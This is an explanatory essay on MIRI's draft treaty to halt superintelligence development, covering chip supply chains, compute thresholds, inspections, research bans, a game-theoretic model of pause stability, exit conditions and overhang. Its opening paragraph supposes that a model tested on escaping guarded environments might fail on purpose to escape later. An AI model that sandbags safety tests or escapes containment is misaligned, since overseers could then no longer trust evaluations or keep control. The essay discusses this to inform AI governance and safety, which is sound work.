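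Evidence that defenses would hold against a superintelligence is much harder to specify. Researchers could instruct increasingly capable models to escape from closely guarded test environments and see whether the defenses keep holding. If the defenses held repeatedly, that would justify more confidence in defending against the models tested, and perhaps against slightly stronger ones. But a model with the goal of escaping later might have good reason to fail on purpose during the test.

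## How control of AI chips would enforce a halt

If nobody can rely on defenses against a superintelligence, governments have to stop developers from building one, and to do that they need an input they can find and count. AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but compute comes from physical chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute governable:

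- **Detectability:** large-scale training takes so many chips and so much power that outsiders can notice it.
- **Excludability:** a government can keep a chip away from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a finished model.
- **Quantifiability:** people can measure computing power, report it and check the reports.
- **Concentration:** a small number of companies dominate several key steps of chip production.

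Concentration matters most for chips that nobody has made yet, and detectability for those that companies already own.

### Who makes the chips

Scher and colleagues describe a very narrow supply chain:

| Step | Main suppliers | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | Designs the vast majority |
| Making EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Sole maker |
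| Fabricating the most advanced processors | TSMC, in Taiwan | About 90% of the market |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two or three companies dominate |

These figures date from November 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares may have changed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still counted only a small handful of companies that fabricate cutting-edge chips, naming TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC. Production remains concentrated, but China has a growing supply chain of its own. That supply chain would matter less if China joined the halt, since inspectors could work at SMIC too. If China stayed out, export controls could slow its chipmaking but probably not stop it.

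In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processor for all AI chips, though he called this speculative. If he is roughly right, inspectors could track nearly every new chip by starting at a few factories.

Efforts to keep AI chips out of particular countries have already proved imperfect. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and the draft agreement uses it as the unit of computing capacity. The tenfold range shows that people outside the smuggling networks know little about how many chips were smuggled.

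Another weakness of limiting the number of operations (FLOP) used in training is that this number doesn't directly measure the capabilities governments fear, which are hard to predict before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, and use FLOP only because they can measure it.

### What the limits mean in practice

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, used about four times that amount.

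Many existing models have public weights, so no government can recall them. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the compute used to make DeepSeek-R1.

Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, which gives the following times:

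| H100-equivalents | To 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | To 10^24 FLOP (the ceiling) | To the scale of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 47 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4.7 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11 hours |

Large clusters would take somewhat longer in practice, because chips lose efficiency when many work together. Even so, a country that expelled its inspectors could pass the ceiling within a day at a single large data center.

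A violator that passed the ceiling would still be far from superintelligence, and nobody knows how long the rest would take. But the example shows why the draft's critics worry about breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited capability. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and political will to make up for the shorter breakout time, which means inspectors have to be on site before a prohibited run begins.

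All these limits are provisional. In a 2025 talk, Scher set the limit on unmonitored chips at eight H100s, and the November draft raised it to 16. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and the limits would become less effective as algorithms improve.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, put it under monitoring and register it. Owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

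Governments would first require owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the largest sites. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find as well. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

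Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to the objection that this effort is unnecessary because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. The table above supports them, since a thousand missing chips could reach the ceiling in 12 days, even though they would be a tiny fraction of the world's stock.

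Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they were installed at a registered site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every council member, because chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after that country has left the agreement.

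Inspectors at a registered site would have to work out what the chips are doing. Running an existing model, called inference, would remain legal. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips can make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. If these checks left inspectors unsure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

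A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. A French hospital training a medium-sized model might therefore need American and Chinese approval, though the draft allows exemptions for medical technology.

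### When someone breaks the rules

A member that suspects another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council would have to approve each request by consensus, and the suspected country would then have to open the site within 24 hours. But the draft does not exclude the suspected country from the vote, so the United States or China could use its council seat to block an inspection on its own territory.

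This is a serious weakness, because each country most fears that the other is cheating. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required only a majority of a 15-member council. The November draft is probably easier for the two powers to sign, but it protects them less from each other. Scher and colleagues would partly compensate by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

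By default, members of the agreement would not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside it. Those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Scher and colleagues hope that the right to own chips will persuade most countries to join.

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes "protective actions," including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. An attacking government would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender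 or disable its large clusters, and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Both show that governments will sometimes use force against a dangerous technology program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A strike on a data center in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, whatever the other members had promised about retaliation.

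Advocates of a halt argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept limited force, and that stating the consequences in advance makes violations less likely. This is plausible for a small country that defies both great powers. Enforcement between the great powers depends mostly on each believing that superintelligence would destroy it too.

### Why the plan also restricts research

The draft restricts research because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI with the permitted chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, home computers will eventually become dangerous. They argue that monitoring people's home computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, and that restricting research is the way to avoid such monitoring. A sudden invention, or a form of AI that needs far fewer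 chips, could undermine the agreement with much less warning.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that could undermine monitoring. Some of this could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

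Verifying this would be much harder than counting chips, though it helps that few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and Scher suggests that tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. Inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

Experiments to develop new AI methods can be very small. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than half of what the agreement would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher eventually needs more chips to find out whether a discovery works at scale. Chip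 controls are therefore better at stopping people from using a new method than from inventing it.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support the research restrictions. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An AI system could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets, though someone would have to make sure the AI was competent and honest. Other ideas, such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers and polygraph tests, are more intrusive. Scher says some of the 28 aren't ready to use and some may turn out to be undesirable.

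The law itself would probably deter most people from doing frontier research. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That reduction becomes less reassuring as AI takes over more of the research, because the remaining people could then accomplish much more. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

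American courts might also object to a ban on research as a restriction on free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case in 1979. In his talk, Scher admits that the law is ambiguous but argues that banning AI research is "only a little crazy" because governments already restrict other dangerous research.

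### Privacy and sovereignty

Foreign inspectors might see some of the medical records, bank data, trade secrets and military plans that data centers hold. Scher and colleagues propose logging and supervising inspectors' access to training data, and barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated checks and have fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

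That concession may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it is risky. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be unable to see what a rival is doing inside its military facilities, so inspections would be lightest at the sites that are hardest to monitor by other means. They also concede that countries might resent different rules for different sites. Separately, governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers, which is one of the drawbacks of a halt.

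Smaller countries might object that two governments would control a technology everyone uses. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can act quickly, that it reflects who leads in AI, and that countries with special leverage could join later. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would have a strong claim to a seat.

Taiwan is a harder case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest using its nuclear arrangements as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

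### What governments could do now

Inspectors could start visiting large data centers without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. Two rival powers would probably want something close to the top level, which includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, but the researchers who devised the scale say that this level is not yet feasible.

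*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors, but only MIRI's would gather chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think this is the only workable option governments currently have, apart from destroying the chips, because today's chips aren't secure enough to monitor remotely.

Better chips might eventually make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop monitoring features that could resist tampering by a capable government. By November 2025 they had seen no significant progress. They think that once the features were ready, governments could take another one to two years to add them to chips they were already tracking.

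Other researchers are working on equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring rivals to agree on a processor they both trust. The record would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether that use was legal.

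Governments could test some of these tools before agreeing to a halt, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to do so. For example, officials could ask a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which would show whether the buyer still had them. Nobody uses this method to enforce export controls today, but governments could introduce it with existing technology or legal frameworks. American officials would learn a good deal about tracking chips abroad, but less about what China would demand to see in American data centers.

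## How long limits on compute would hold, and how a halt would end

A ceiling on compute gets weaker every year, even if inspectors find every chip and nobody cheats, because methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, five years after governments sign the agreement, a training run at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match one that would have needed 3^5 × 10^24, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, at the time of signing.

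The 16-chip limit on unmonitored hardware weakens just as fast. To stop small private clusters from becoming more capable, governments would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and two chips after two. After three years the limit would be 0.6 of a chip, so the owner of a single H100 would have to keep it in a monitored building.

Because the draft sets this limit in H100-equivalents, faster chips don't loosen it, but they do make it cheaper to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the price of the largest legal private cluster would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $135,000 in 2030.

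The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and Washington or Beijing could block that approval. Keeping pace with a threefold decline each year for five years would bring the ceiling down to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which the draft first requires approval. Both governments would have to agree each year to outlaw work that had been legal.

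### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from general data. Their next study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), has a higher main estimate of about sixfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). When they instead measured the decline directly from individual models, their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they called this method quite unreliable.

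A MIRI researcher used the same direct method in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the researcher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year at the median across levels, and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average.

| Yearly decline | A 10^24 run after one year does what took | After five years | The 16-chip limit reaches one chip after |
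|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 19 months |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^32 | 8 months |

The five-year figures in the last two rows are not reliable enough to take literally. A million H100s would need about 32 years to perform 10^30 operations, and the trend behind those rows is based on about two years of data. But even the one-year figures are a problem for a treaty with fixed limits.

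The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI researcher measured how soon others can catch up by repeating an existing capability with less compute. Followers have an advantage over a pioneer because they know the capability is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues left models trained this way, known as distilled models, out of their main estimate to isolate the relationship between a model's own training compute and its capability. Their main estimate depends heavily on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

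The higher figures also have problems. Results for single capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that a result so sensitive to small choices is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. He agreed, though, that threefold is too low a figure for catching up. Shah and the MIRI researcher then forecast how much compute it would take in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. The MIRI researcher's central guess implied a twentyfold decline, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold, and Shah's implied about thirteenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an interval from twofold to 50-fold.

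A compute ceiling can become less effective as developers learn to match older models with less compute. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests and took roughly a tenth of the compute. At about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have been under the draft's ceiling, which Qwen2.5-72B far exceeded.

The relevant rate of progress depends on what governments fear. If they fear that terrorists will reproduce an existing capability, the catch-up figures are the relevant ones. A secret project trying to surpass every existing model has nobody to copy, so it might progress more slowly.

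### What a research ban could slow

Suppose criminal penalties cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slows in proportion. If the 16-chip limit would otherwise fall threefold a year, it would now take about 25 years to reach one chip instead of two and a half. If it would otherwise fall sixteenfold a year, it would take ten years instead of one.

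Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If progress depends on the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort still produces about a third of the progress. The limit would then last eight years in the threefold case and a little over three in the sixteenfold case. So under a ban that works fairly well, the limit might last a decade or more, or only a few years. A halt that has to last for decades would need further cuts to the limits.

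The ceiling would itself slow progress in methods, because some inventions save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some of the gains that seem to come from new ideas may therefore come from using an old idea in bigger models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed ceiling.

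Better data would keep improving models under a compute ceiling. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gains, and cites an early distilled model, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Because MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models, a violator could use one as a teacher. But a student model is seldom much more capable than its teacher, so distillation threatens the limits mainly by helping violators match the best model available when the halt began.

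### More capability without more training

The draft's thresholds count operations used in training, but a model can also improve by using more operations on each answer, as reasoning models do. Part of the decline that the MIRI researcher measured is a shift of work from training to use, because the researcher tested reasoning models at their highest effort and didn't count the operations they used to answer.

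Under the draft, a company could run an old model for longer, or run thousands of copies together, without starting a training run. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models also leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompting. Scher and colleagues say that methods that make much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement. Inspectors could limit how much inference a data center does, but this would also restrict the permitted uses that the plan was designed to protect.

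The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would also let developers add 10% to the compute used for a model that originally took 10^24 FLOP. That is probably more than most developers in the MIRI researcher's sample used for later training, though inspectors could still refuse new methods.

A form of AI that needed little compute would be a worse problem, because any FLOP limit low enough to catch it would also restrict ordinary computing. The draft tries to cover this case by defining AI so broadly that Scher and colleagues worry the definition might include spellcheckers. Although a broad definition would outlaw the new method, it wouldn't help anyone detect it.

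### Why breakout time shrinks during an honored pause

Even if none of this happens and the research ban works perfectly, a halt could become less stable because factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code.

In the model, a leader is six months ahead of a follower. Their progress runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that diffuses from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

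If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion is quick while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. With a constant pace of research the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research.

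If both countries now pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each country's compute still doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret program started after two years would have 16 times the compute and do research four times as fast. The follower's breakout time, the time it needs to pass the leader's frozen frontier, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be good enough at the start but too slow after a year.

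### When cooperation pays

Gan then asks whether both countries would accept the monitoring needed to prevent cheating. Each country gets a payoff that combines its value from survival, its share of control over the future and its costs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

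If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own program, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the expected number of findings per month against a country that is cheating, w the time available to respond, and η the cost of each unit of monitoring. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being attractive when m is at least ξ/w, where

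ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding the race. When the two countries' payoffs and costs are the same, cooperation is therefore possible only if

ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, so cooperation requires a response time of at least 6.89 months. The follower's breakout time drops below that at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the pause's benefit for either side.

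Even before then, as in Roussel and colleagues' game, both countries race if each expects the other to.

### What produces 18.9 months

Gan calls the date a conditional boundary and not an estimated treaty lifetime. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the length of takeoff come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A includes a five-year pause. No evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The example gives the leader a fixed breakout time of 12 months and assumes that a country can restart without delay. The proposed pause lasts 36 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

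| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader's breakout time shrinks too | 12.4 |
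| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The similarity of the two countries matters a great deal, because a follower that does most of its own research can break out faster. If China depends less on American ideas than the example assumes, a pause would be harder to keep. The length of takeoff, though sharply disputed elsewhere in this debate, hardly matters here.

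Gan also assumes that a country wins decisively once it passes the level of AI its rival had reached when it paused. But in the same model, if the leader waited out the whole pause and a follower passed it, the follower would still lose the race to the final milestone, because the leader would restart with far more research capacity. A temporary lead is worth breaking a treaty for only if a country can use it immediately, perhaps as a weapon.

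The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout succeeds about 68% of the time, and cheating is unattractive only because the consequences of failure are so severe. Scher and colleagues say that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. With a 12-month response time, monitoring that catches nine in ten breakouts would cost about three and a half times what either country gains from the pause.

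In other ways, the example is too pessimistic about MIRI's plan. The only punishment in the game is a return to racing, but the draft agreement adds sanctions and, as a last resort, force. If such threats cut the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.7, the response time needed would fall from 6.9 months to about 2.3. If the draft's cap on chip production kept the stock of chips from growing, a breakout would take as long in the tenth year as in the first.

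Fear of catastrophe can make a halt easier or harder to sustain. In the game, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 20% if only one advances. If governments thought a lone secret program carried a 35% risk, they would do better by cooperating than by breaking out, and nobody would need to be deterred. But when Gan substitutes the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. Governments that are too afraid of a race to restart one need another way to punish cheating.

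### Who decides that a halt is over

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would need to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and development would resume in a single project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment and concentrated power.

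The condition about alignment may be impossible to meet convincingly. During the halt, researchers could test alignment methods only on models the agreement permits. If MIRI is right that the worst failures appear only in far more capable systems, a long record of success with weak models would be little evidence that the methods will work on stronger ones. Experts could wait for a theory that explains why a method will keep working as systems become more capable, but nobody knows whether one will come in ten years or ever. Since the Executive Council needs consensus, either the United States or China could also refuse to end the halt after the other was satisfied.

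Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for a better procedure. He distinguishes conditions for raising the compute limit by a step from conditions for ending the agreement. He finds no useful model in the treaties he surveyed, which include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, START and the Montreal Protocol. None lists criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

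Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality of an exit condition, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when people try to game it. AI companies would try to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and others might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed. He ranks sovereignty second, because governments will be more likely to break an agreement that they cannot legally leave. Ease of verification is third and precedent is last.

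Even if an expert council is accurate, somebody has to decide what to ask it. If its task is to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, governments may reject the answer because they tolerate more risk or care more about unemployment. Finke suggests instead giving the council a list of specific technical problems, such as proving that an AI system meets a safety requirement. It is easier to tell when someone has solved such a problem, but the list might be the wrong one.

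A fixed term is the easiest condition to verify. It also gives developers a date to prepare for and lobbyists a vote to influence. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement runs for a set period while a new organization works out the conditions for resuming development safely. This lets governments sign before they agree on what "safe" means, but they may still disagree when the period ends.

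He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with a year in MIRI's draft. No one has built a frontier data center in less than four months, so members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started one. But the shorter notice would give members less warning when another member withdrew.

### How a halt could collapse

Governments that decide to end a halt can lift it in steps, with inspectors still in place. If the halt collapses, the limits and the inspections disappear together, and both sides race with whatever chips and methods they have accumulated. Scher and colleagues expect the pressure on a halt to come from countries outside the agreement and from secret projects run by states inside it. They imagine leaders weighing the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and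 building superintelligence themselves.

A false alarm could end a pause just as real cheating could. In Gan's game, the threat to restart keeps the follower honest, and carrying it out ends the pause. The game assumes that every finding is true and public, but real intelligence is often ambiguous. A government may therefore destroy a working agreement by restarting too readily, or lose its chance to respond by waiting for proof.

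Small annual risks add up over the decades MIRI has in mind. If a halt had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse within 30 years would be about 26%. At 5% a year, it would be about 79%.

Short, renewable terms might make collapse less likely. When the time left in a pause is shorter than the breakout time, a follower that cheats cannot get ahead of the leader before the leader is due to restart. In Gan's example, a first term of just under 12 months would meet that condition without any monitoring, but a renewal after two years could last only about five and a half months. Each term would have to be shorter than the last unless governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing.

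## What a halt costs if progress turns out to be gradual

Whether a halt is worth decades of restrictions depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, as gradualists expect, that AI takes fifteen years to get from roughly human level to superintelligence, that its failures show up while people can still repair them, and that developers do repair them. These are separate assumptions, since slow progress doesn't guarantee visible failures. If all three hold, a halt would impose decades of restrictions to prevent very little harm.

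Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think it is uniquely dangerous. If progress turns out to be gradual, a halt would also stop many years of AI development that people could have managed safely.

### Benefits that arrive late

The economic cost depends on how much of AI's future benefit needs systems more capable than today's, which nobody knows. Suppose steadily improving AI would add one percentage point a year to world economic growth, while AI frozen at its present level would add 0.4 points as businesses learned to use it. After a ten-year halt, the world economy would be about 6% smaller than without the halt, and the output lost over the decade would total about a third of a year's production. If frozen AI added 0.9 points instead, the economy would be only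 about 1% smaller.

Semafor's *View* column supports the more hopeful figure, arguing that even if frontier development stopped today, current AI could drive years of innovation and growth, provided companies build more data centers. The column offers a columnist's judgment without an estimate, but the claim is plausible because companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology.

MIRI's exemptions for existing and specialized AI would preserve much of this benefit, and Scher and colleagues hope the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI. Their hope is reasonable for medical tasks that a specialized system can do, such as reading scans, but much less so if the next big discoveries need an AI that can read a whole literature, form a hypothesis and plan the experiments. The research ban is meant to stop developers from improving such general abilities. Most of the loss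 would be delay. A treatment that arrives in 2045 instead of 2035 would still help everyone who falls ill afterward, but it would come too late for people who died of the illness during those ten years.

### What frozen systems can't teach

Gradualists expect to make AI safe by building slightly stronger systems, watching them fail and fixing them. A halt would prevent them from building those systems. Existing models would be exempt, including those far above the ceiling for new training, so researchers could still study them. This is valuable because nobody fully understands these models.

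Gan's model of a pause gives a rough idea of what is at stake. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the monthly chance of catastrophe to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Gan assumes in this example that researchers learn equally fast however capable their models are, so a pause doesn't slow their learning.

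If researchers learned only half as much from frozen models as from improving ones, a year of work would cut the hazard to 60% of its starting level, and five years would cut it to about 7.6% instead of 0.6%. A pause would free some chips for safety research, but in Gan's model, quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. That would offset the slower learning only if researchers learned at least two-thirds as much from frozen models as from improving ones.

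Even the slower rate is a big improvement, and all these inputs are assumptions. A gradualist would object more to the idea that safety knowledge is all of one kind. Five more years of studying a model that can't run a company won't show researchers how a model behaves when it does run one. They can still learn this later if governments lift the halt in small steps, but they may never get the chance if it ends suddenly.

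### Overhang

Ending a halt suddenly is dangerous because of overhang, the unused compute or methods that accumulate during the halt. From 2019 to 2025, the leading computing clusters became about 2.5 times as powerful each year. If that growth continued through a five-year ban on frontier training, a developer could then start a training run about 98 times (2.5^5) as large as the largest one possible when the halt began.

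Without a halt, developers would also have reached that size in five years. But with a new model every six months, each would have used about 1.6 times the compute of the last, and people would have had nine intermediate models to learn from, all of which a developer could skip after a halt.

The resulting jump in capability might be very large, so a halt could turn a gradual takeoff into an abrupt one. Cunningham's team estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If doubling compute adds as much, a run 98 times larger would add about 30 points at once, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

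This may overstate the problem. Companies buy large clusters partly to train frontier models, so they would probably buy fewer during a halt. Engineers would also be wise to work up to the largest run in stages, because methods that work at a small scale often fail at a large one. But if the agreement collapsed, developers racing each other might get through those stages in months.

Advocates of a halt can reply that governments should limit chip production and research as well as training. MIRI's draft restricts research, but it tracks new chips without limiting their number. The table shows how much limiting both might help by comparing the effective size of the first unrestricted training run with that of the largest run possible when the halt began, counting better methods as extra compute. Methods improve threefold a year without restrictions and at a tenth of that pace under the research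 ban.

| During the halt | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, with no research ban | 56 | 24,000 |
| Clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, with a research ban | 7.8 | 170 |
| Clusters stay the same size, with no research ban | 9 | 243 |
| Clusters grow 1.2-fold a year, with a research ban | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Clusters stay the same size, with a research ban | 1.2 | 1.7 |

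Either restriction alone leaves a large overhang after five years, while the two together nearly remove it. But if Semafor's columnist is right that today's AI needs more data centers to deliver its benefits, a cap on chips would take away some of the benefits that the exemption for existing AI was supposed to protect. A hospital that wanted to run an existing model would have to compete with every other user for a nearly fixed supply of chips.

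Governments could instead allow more chips but keep the connections between them too slow for large training runs. This would reduce the overhang only by however long it took a developer to rewire the data center.

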